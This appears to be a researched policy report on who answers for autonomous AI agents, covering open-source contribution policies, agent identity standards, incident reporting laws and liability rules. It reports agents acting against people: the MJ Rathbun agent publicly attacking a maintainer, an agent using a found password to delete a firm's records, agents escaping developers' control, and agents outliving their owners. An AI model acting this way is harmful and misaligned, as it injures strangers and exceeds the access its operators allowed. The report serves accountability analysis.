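The agent's soul document contained instructions to have strong opinions and "Don't stand down", but none to attack anyone. Some lines contain errors that look human, such as "Your a scientific programming God!" Others read like AI writing, and OpenClaw's default document has a line inviting agents to edit it. The operator claimed not to know when some of the most combative lines had appeared. Without earlier versions of the file, nobody can tell whether the operator or the agent wrote them.

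Even the operator's denial is unclear. One line of the message, as published, reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". The context suggests that the operator left out "not", but a statement this careless needs support from logs.

Shambaugh's 75% estimate is a reasonable personal judgment, not a measured probability. The virtual machine's logs and the providers' records could probably settle the question, but the public evidence can't, and it doesn't identify the operator. Shambaugh found clues to the operator's location but withheld them to avoid a witch hunt. His offer of anonymity probably helped him get an explanation, but it left nobody publicly answerable.

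He asked the operator to shut down the agent and asked GitHub to keep the agent's account as a public record. The account then became inactive.

### What open-source projects require

Manita and Amari compared the AI policies of six open-source projects and foundations. Only two, matplotlib and LLVM (which makes tools for building software), address contributions from an agent with no human contributor, and both prohibit them. The other four hold "the contributor" responsible without explaining what happens if there isn't one.

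| Organization | Rule on responsibility | Overall score out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| LLVM | Bans autonomous agents; a human must answer reviewers' questions | 20 |
| matplotlib | Bans agents from interacting with the project; may ban or report users | 18 |
| OpenInfra | Requires AI labels and human review, but does not ban agents | 18 |
| SymPy | Requires contributors to understand AI-generated code | 12 |
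| Apache Software Foundation | Relies on its contributor agreement | 10 |
| Linux Foundation | Gives general guidance, mostly about licensing | 7 |

The scores cover disclosure, responsibility, human oversight, licensing, enforcement and the burden on maintainers. They are rough because they add together different kinds of things and no independent coders have checked them. A foundation that writes mainly about copyright will score poorly even if it covers copyright well.

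MJ Rathbun also submitted code to SymPy, a mathematics library. Its maintainers rejected the submission, although their policy assumed that a human was operating the AI tool. The next day, Manita proposed an amendment to the policy, so he was both a participant and a researcher. SymPy closed the proposal without adopting it, and the issue was still open on May 7, 2026.

A ban on agent contributions gives maintainers a clear reason to close a pull request, but it doesn't help them find the operator. The attack on Shambaugh came after matplotlib had enforced its ban. Projects that accept agents could require working contact details for a human before reviewing any code, so that they at least have someone to notify.

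### Identifiers and registries

A more general solution is to give each agent an identifier that links it to a responsible person. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls this "traceable identity", which combines a unique identifier with credentials that expire, cover only specified tasks and can't be transferred between agents. Organizations would also need rules for agents that keep running after the session in which a user authorized them.

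Standards work is at an early stage. In April 2026, *AI Identity* (2026) found that no technical standard covered every step by which a person passes authority to an agent and the agent passes it on. Several efforts are under way:

- The US National Institute of Standards and Technology asked how to identify agents and replace or revoke their keys in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026). It received more than 600 responses and plans a demonstration project, according to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. Its questions focus on companies managing their own agents, while a victim needs to identify someone else's.
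- The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, discussed agent identity at its November 2026 meeting. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, describes a debate over whether an identifier should refer to a piece of software or to one running copy of it.
- The Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents* offers a draft specification that ties an agent to an internet domain, a certificate and a public log. This shows who controls the domain name, but a victim may still have to find out who owns it.

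US Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act would require companies that provide agents to link each one to its human operator's identity, according to CyberScoop. Providers would register with the Federal Trade Commission, and large platforms could refuse unregistered providers, according to a summary from Warner's office (2026). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the bill also calls for standards to verify an agent's identity and registration. A registry of providers would do little to identify someone who runs OpenClaw at home, because there may be no company to register.

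China has designed a national system that hides the owner's name from businesses. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, describe how it would work:

1. A person proves their identity to a service run by the Ministry of Public Security.
2. The person links an agent to a pseudonym. A second agency, the State Information Center, keeps that link but does not know the person's name.
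3. The agent signs its requests to services that require accountability. Each service can check that the agent has a verified owner but can't see who it is.
4. If the agent causes harm, a legal authority can compel both agencies to provide their records and combine them.

The system was due to launch in the third quarter of 2026. Some of the paper's authors work for organizations that run parts of it. They acknowledge its main weakness, which is that no technical barrier stops a government that controls both agencies from identifying anyone it likes.

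### Privacy and evasion

Flanagan objects to identifiers mainly because companies could use them to connect a person's activities across many services. An agent's requests might reveal that its user has a medical condition and is secretly looking for a job. She points out that a service can verify an agent's authority without learning the user's name, which is a good reason to keep proof of authority separate from the user's identity.

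*Private Again* (2026) discusses agents that pay with cryptocurrency or single-use card numbers. Requiring identification would defeat the purpose of an anonymous agent, but exempting such agents from financial rules could help money launderers. *Private Again* suggests that insurance might compensate fraud victims when investigators cannot find the culprit. Insurance would not stop the agent, however.

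Criminals can evade a registry by using stolen credentials, paying someone else to register or avoiding services that check. Identifiers are therefore most useful for reaching honest operators who have lost track of an agent. If enough services refuse unregistered agents, identifiers could also limit what those agents can do. A reasonable compromise would be to require a traceable identity for risky actions, such as moving money, and keep the owner's name sealed unless a court orders its release.

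### Whom to notify

Unlike a driver after a crash, a person whose software agent harms a stranger has no general duty under US law to come forward. Some victims, operators and AI developers have specific reporting duties, and others can report voluntarily.

| Recipient | Who reports | Required? | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police | Anyone; in the US, the FBI also takes online crime reports | Usually voluntary | At once if someone is in danger |
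| National computer emergency team | Organization under attack | Voluntary for many; required for important services in the EU after a significant incident | In the EU, a warning within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72 |
| EU data protection authority | Organization responsible for leaked personal data | Yes, unless the leak is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours |
| AI Incident Database | Anyone | Voluntary | None |
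| California Office of Emergency Services | Developers of frontier AI models; members of the public | Required for developers, voluntary for the public | For developers, 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| EU AI Office | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Yes, for serious incidents | Without undue delay |
| National authority under the EU AI Act | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Yes, once the high-risk rules apply | Usually 15 days, but less for the gravest incidents |

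Anyone whose systems are under attack should first contact the police and the national computer emergency team. An incident database can preserve a public record, as one did for Shambaugh, but its staff cannot order anyone to stop an agent.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, reproduced in LegiScan's *CA SB53*, took effect on January 1, 2026. According to the National Law Review, it covers "critical safety incidents", which include a loss of control that causes death or injury and a model's use of deception to escape its developer's controls. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation, according to another National Law Review article. The public can file confidential reports through a portal described in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The attack on Shambaugh would probably not have qualified, because it damaged his reputation but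 did not physically injure him. The operator would also have had no duty to report it, since the law places that duty on frontier model developers.

Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents. A July 2026 amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Companies that use a high-risk system will then have to report serious incidents to its provider and the authorities.

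An agent that contributes to open-source software is unlikely to count as high-risk. The Act's duties for companies that use AI also don't apply to people who use it for purely personal, nonprofessional purposes, so a hobbyist in the position of MJ Rathbun's operator would probably not have to report anything.

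## Deciding who pays for what an unattended agent does

Even if a victim finds an agent's operator, the operator may not be liable or may have no money. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) points out that because federal AI legislation is moving slowly, suing under existing law is one of the key ways for American victims to get redress in the near term.

Suppose an employee of a small retailer sets an agent to compare suppliers' prices and goes home. Overnight, the agent finds a furniture wholesaler's password in a public file, logs in and deletes its order records. The wholesaler spends $60,000 rebuilding the records and loses $140,000 in profits. The agent runs on a rented server, using a commercial AI model and a free program that volunteers wrote.

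| Possible defendant | Best claim | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Employee who set the agent going | Careless setup or supervision | The precautions were reasonable, or the employee cannot pay |
| Employer | The employee was negligent while doing their job | The employee was running the agent for private purposes |
| Model provider | Careless design or testing, or a defective product | The agent program or its settings caused the failure |
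| Authors of the agent program | Careless design, such as no approval step for deletions | Nobody sold the program, or the authors cannot pay |
| Hosting company or platform | It ignored a well-supported warning | It had no warning, and no duty to check what customers run |

### Agency law, negligence and contracts

Agency law determines when one person is legally responsible for what another does on their behalf. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai, 2026) states that the law defines agency as a consensual relationship between two persons, one of whom acts under the other's control. Despite the law's apparent fit, AI agents do not meet this definition because software is not a legal person and cannot consent.

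Applying agency law literally could also reward carelessness, because a principal's liability depends partly on how much control they have. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver's warning that operators "could avoid liability by failing to control the AI programs they operate".

The wholesaler would do better to look for a person's own negligence. A principal can be liable for carelessly selecting, training or supervising a human agent, and Kolt suggests a similar rule for AI. Here, the employee let the agent log in to any site it could reach. The retailer would normally be liable for that mistake, even if managers did not know about the agent. Blycha and colleagues argue that directors ought to know about such agents, because employees so often use them without approval.

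Contract claims are simpler. If the agent had ordered 50 chairs, the wholesaler could probably have demanded payment from the retailer. Under a Connecticut statute, for example, electronic agents can form a contract even if no person reviewed what they did. But *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that the agent must act within its scope. An order for 5,000 chairs might not qualify if the wholesaler should have noticed the mistake.

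Model providers' terms usually make customers responsible for how they use the model and limit what the provider owes them. Those terms cannot bind the wholesaler, which never agreed to them, but they may prevent the retailer from recovering any of the $200,000 from the provider.

Burgess (2026) defends a similar division in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that responsibility passes to whoever chooses to accept and use a service, and ultimately to the agent's owner. This is reasonable when the owner can judge the risk, but a small retailer cannot inspect a model for hidden faults.

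### Moffatt v. Air Canada and newer rulings

The best-known ruling concerned bad advice from a chatbot. In November 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that travelers could claim a reduced bereavement fare up to 90 days after buying a ticket. Another page on its website said the airline did not accept claims after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets, and Air Canada refused a partial refund.

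In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims, called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. The tribunal awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, for a total of C$812.02 with interest and fees.

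The case is good evidence that a company cannot blame its chatbot, but it is weaker support for claims by people who are not the company's customers. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care because Moffatt was a customer, which the wholesaler was not. The airline also defended itself poorly, relying on a contract term without supplying the text.

Courts have since disagreed about how much warnings protect AI companies:

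- Georgia, May 2025. A state court rejected radio host Mark Walters's defamation claim against OpenAI. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that Walters faced accusations of embezzlement. The court gave weight to OpenAI's warnings about errors and found no negligence or damages.
- Munich, May 2026. A regional court held Google directly liable after its AI Overviews wrongly linked a publisher to subscription scams, according to Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*. The court rejected the defense that users could check for themselves and called the summaries "above all an expression of Google's business activities", as Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, reports. It granted an interim injunction, so the case did not decide damages.

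Neither case involved software that acted by itself. The argument that people can check an AI's output is even weaker for software that does. The wholesaler had no chance to check anything before the agent deleted its records.

California's law AB 316 also rejects an AI's autonomy as a complete defense, according to *Acting with AI* (2026). The victim still has to prove everything else, including who was careless and how that carelessness caused the loss.

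The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face led to the most prominent lawsuit so far. On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for unfair business practices and creating a public nuisance. The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of agents in more than 80 incidents but publicly disclosed only 27 (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

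The suit seeks court orders, restitution, OpenAI's profits from the alleged violations, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would total $400,000, though it could count violations differently. The penalties would not compensate Hugging Face, which would probably need its own claim to recover its costs.

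### Why an agent's state of mind is a poor test

Many legal claims depend on what the wrongdoer knew or intended. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, for example, lets victims sue over some intrusions, but only if the wrongdoer accessed the computer intentionally. The retailer's employee intended only to compare prices. If the court looked instead at the agent's intention, it might find none, and the claim would fail however much damage the agent had done. The Act also rules out claims for negligently designed software.

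*The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) proposes two ways around the problem that software has no intentions. Courts could presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does, or they could ignore intention and ask whether the people behind the program took reasonable care. The law sometimes protects people who meant no harm because it does not want to discourage them from speaking or acting freely, but software has no such freedom to protect.

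*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) proposes treating an AI's conduct as intentional for particular legal purposes, based on a list of factors, without making the AI a legal person. This could help a victim whose claim requires proof of intent. But courts would need reliable evidence of why the agent acted, and the agent's own explanations may not provide it.

People's choices are usually easier to prove. *Operational Agency* (2026) proposes that courts examine the developer's design decisions. If the agent's logs contained a warning about a danger, the developer would be treated as having known about it. The developer could avoid liability if a user had deliberately bypassed strong safeguards.

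Blaming the software can also cost the victim money. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), mock jurors divided fault among the victim, the company deploying an AI system, its user and the system itself. In one scenario, three of them gave the victim 10%, the company 40%, the user 35% and the AI 15%. Because an AI cannot pay, someone else, possibly the victim, has to bear its share.

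Applied to a $200,000 loss, those percentages would produce very different awards:

- If the company absorbs the AI's 15%, the victim recovers $180,000.
- If all three absorb it in proportion to their own fault, the victim's share rises to 11.8% and the award falls to about $176,500.
- If the victim absorbs it, the award falls to $150,000.

### When the agent counts as a product

Product liability could help a victim who cannot prove that anyone was careless. The European directive treats software as a product, but the wholesaler could not use it, because only natural persons can claim. The directive covers injury, property damage and lost data, but not data used for professional purposes, so a photographer could claim for family photos that an agent erased but not for clients' pictures.

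The directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. If a company builds such code into a product it sells, the company is liable for defects in the code, not the volunteers who wrote it. If a hobbyist downloads the same program and runs it at home, there may be no manufacturer to sue over it, although a commercial model provider could still be liable for a defect in the model.

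American courts are less consistent about whether software is a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a teenager's suicide to proceed against Character Technologies, which makes a chatbot app. The judge treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed. The ruling came early in the case and did not decide whether the design was defective.

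Even if an agent is a product, American law often denies compensation for purely financial losses, in both product liability and negligence cases. The wholesaler would argue that the agent damaged its property by deleting its records, and that the lost profits followed from that damage. If the agent had only overloaded the wholesaler's website for a week, the claim would be weaker, because no property would have been damaged.

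Getting compensation for reputational harm usually requires a defamation claim. The target of the MJ Rathbun agent's attack would have had to show that the attack contained false statements of fact, not just insults and opinions, and identify someone legally responsible for publishing those statements. US law generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post.

The EU's proposed AI Liability Directive was meant to make it easier to prove fault in AI cases that product liability does not cover, but the European Commission announced in February 2025 that it was withdrawing the proposal. National law therefore decides most claims by businesses.

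### Choosing who should pay

Kolt would divide liability according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to repair it. A court would look at each party's access to safety information, its power to change the agent, and its technical and financial means.

These criteria can point to different parties. The employee could have prevented the deletion by restricting the agent, but the model provider has far more money. Putting too much weight on resources would make a wealthy company pay for its customers' carelessness. Kolt also warns that if makers of specialized agents are expected to take more care, as agency law would suggest, large developers might stop making such agents and leave the work to companies with less money to spend on safety.

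In *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, Lee objects more broadly that current agency law lacks the tools to deal with how companies build and use AI agents. Kolt's proposal partly avoids this objection because he borrows ideas from agency law without claiming that it applies directly.

Ayres and Balkin rely more on reasonable care. They argue that using software instead of a person should not lower anyone's duty of care. Designers would have to test their systems, filter harmful output, fix new problems and anticipate misuse. Users would have to supervise their agents, and companies hosting AI programs for others would have to make them reasonably safe for ordinary use.

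The weakness of a negligence rule is that the victim bears the loss if everyone was careful. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, questions whether negligence is adequate when reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk to strangers. Ayres and Balkin would allow strict liability, but only where it would also apply to a human doing the same thing.

Defendants may also argue that they could not have foreseen what an agent would do. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* argues that a strange or obscure chain of events should not excuse a developer. Blycha and colleagues point out that the law generally requires only that the kind of harm be foreseeable. After the widely reported deletions of PocketOS's database and Summer Yue's email, a company would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen an agent deleting records.

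A third approach places liability on the "least cost avoider", the party that could have prevented the harm most cheaply. Its supporters disagree about who that is. An article in Lawfare argues for holding the developer liable, because it chooses the training data and safeguards and can spread the cost through its prices. A Cato Institute commentary argues that a financial firm is better placed than its model provider to prevent violations of securities law, because it has a compliance team.

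Both could be right, because the cheapest precaution depends on the failure. The retailer could have given its agent a list of permitted sites at almost no cost, but the wholesaler could have kept its password out of a public file for even less. A strict version of the test might therefore leave the victim with the whole loss. Segal (2026) objects that courts focus too much on the last person to make a decision and too little on the companies that control the training data and can see risks across many users.

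Strict liability would avoid some of this argument. In *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, Logue proposes making manufacturers and deployers pay for all physical injuries arising from AI, regardless of fault. But that rule would not cover the wholesaler's financial loss.

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) considers a rule based on Britain's Animals Act 1971, under which the keeper of a dangerous animal pays for the harm it does. The user would be the agent's keeper, but might escape liability if the agent had never behaved dangerously before. Blycha and colleagues warn that companies facing strict liability might avoid using agents if they had no practical way to manage or insure the risk.

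Making the operator pay is a sensible starting point, because the operator chooses the task and the agent's access. The model provider should share the cost if it knew that the same failure was affecting many customers and did not fix it. The wholesaler would then have a clear defendant, but only if somebody can identify the operator.

### When nobody answers for the agent

If the agent's operator has died, the victim might sue the estate, arguing that the operator was careless to leave the agent running without an expiry date. California generally allows one year from the death to bring such claims, and that year runs even if the harm has not yet happened. An agent on a server prepaid for two years could therefore cause damage after the deadline.

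Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, imagine an agent that earns enough to cover its server costs and causes harm years after its owner's death.

Reid and colleagues explain in their 2026 report on multi-agent risks that one company's precautions cannot solve this problem, because many of the controls available when agents meet on the open internet depend on public infrastructure or collective action. The report identifies who can act on each risk and describes the gaps where nobody can, but it makes no policy recommendations. It assumes that an organization governs at least one of the agents, so it does not directly analyze dealings between two consumers' agents.

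There are four main ways to deal with agents that nobody answers for:

- Refuse service. Blycha and colleagues, who designed a registration system, want organizations to admit only registered agents. This could prevent harm, but it would not compensate anyone whose defenses failed.
- Require insurance or a bond. A bond tied to an agent's registration could pay a victim without anyone finding the owner. Werbach, in *Agents, Inc*, would offer limited liability as an incentive to register, with courts able to remove it as a way of enforcing the rules. But the agents most likely to become untraceable are also the least likely to have cover.
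- Create a compensation fund. Britain's Motor Insurers' Bureau, which insurers finance, compensates people hit by uninsured or untraced drivers. A similar fund could cover unregistered agents. Careful operators would pay for careless ones, and a dishonest business might damage its own records and blame an unknown agent.
- Give the agent limited legal personhood. The victim could then sue the agent itself and collect from its assets.

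Leibo and colleagues base the case for personhood on maritime law. A court can arrest a ship and sell it to pay a claim if its owner is far away or hidden behind shell companies. A court could likewise seize an agent's money or order that its software stop running. Lawmakers could give the agent only the obligations that solve a particular problem, without giving it a vote or any other human right.

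An agent is a poor substitute for a ship, however, because a ship is valuable and hard to copy, while an agent may own nothing but a few dollars of server credit. An operator could also put a risky business in the agent's name and keep the profits elsewhere. Kolt doubts that fines would deter software and warns that designing agents to value their own money could put them in conflict with the people they work for.

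The economist Shruti Rajagopalan argues that legal personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient, according to Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026). Corporations, Hindu idols and rivers have all had legal personality, but they acted through human officeholders whom a court could question and replace, and an orphaned agent has no such officeholder. Courts can seize some property without treating it as a person, so lawmakers could authorize the seizure of an agent's funds without making the agent a legal person.

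### A $200,000 loss with an untraceable owner

Now suppose that nobody can trace the owner of the agent that deleted the wholesaler's records, perhaps because the owner registered it with a stolen identity or never registered it. Assume that the wholesaler can prove its full loss and that each rule covers financial losses. The limits in the table are invented.

| Rule | Registered with a stolen identity | Never registered |
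|---|---|---|
| Existing law, if no other party was at fault | $0 | $0 |
| Model provider pays regardless of fault | $200,000 | $200,000, or $0 if no provider can be identified |
| Services refuse unregistered agents | $0 | $0, but no loss if the block works |
| Compulsory $50,000 bond | $50,000 | $0 |
| Compulsory insurance, up to $100,000 | $100,000 | $0 |
| Fund that pays 80% of proven losses | $160,000 | $160,000 |
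| Limited personhood, if the agent holds $30,000 | $30,000 | $30,000, if a court can find and freeze it |

Refusing service is better than it looks in the table. If it stopped nine out of ten such attacks, ten businesses would lose $200,000 in total instead of $2 million. But the business that the agent did reach would still recover nothing.

Bonds and personhood become less useful when one agent harms many victims. If four businesses each lost $200,000, each would get $12,500 from the bond and $7,500 from the agent's own money. The fund would still pay each business $160,000.

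Insurance and a fund would work best together. If the insurer paid the wholesaler its $100,000 first, the fund would need to add only $60,000 to bring the total to $160,000. If nine out of ten harmful agents were insured, the fund would pay an average of $70,000 for a loss of this size, compared with $160,000 if none were.

The fund would still need a fair source of money. A fixed fee for each registered agent would be easy to avoid, because an operator could do the same work with fewer agents or leave them unregistered. A small charge on hosting and model bills would be harder to avoid and would rise with use. But it would miss people who run open models on their own computers, so other operators would have to cover the losses their agents cause.
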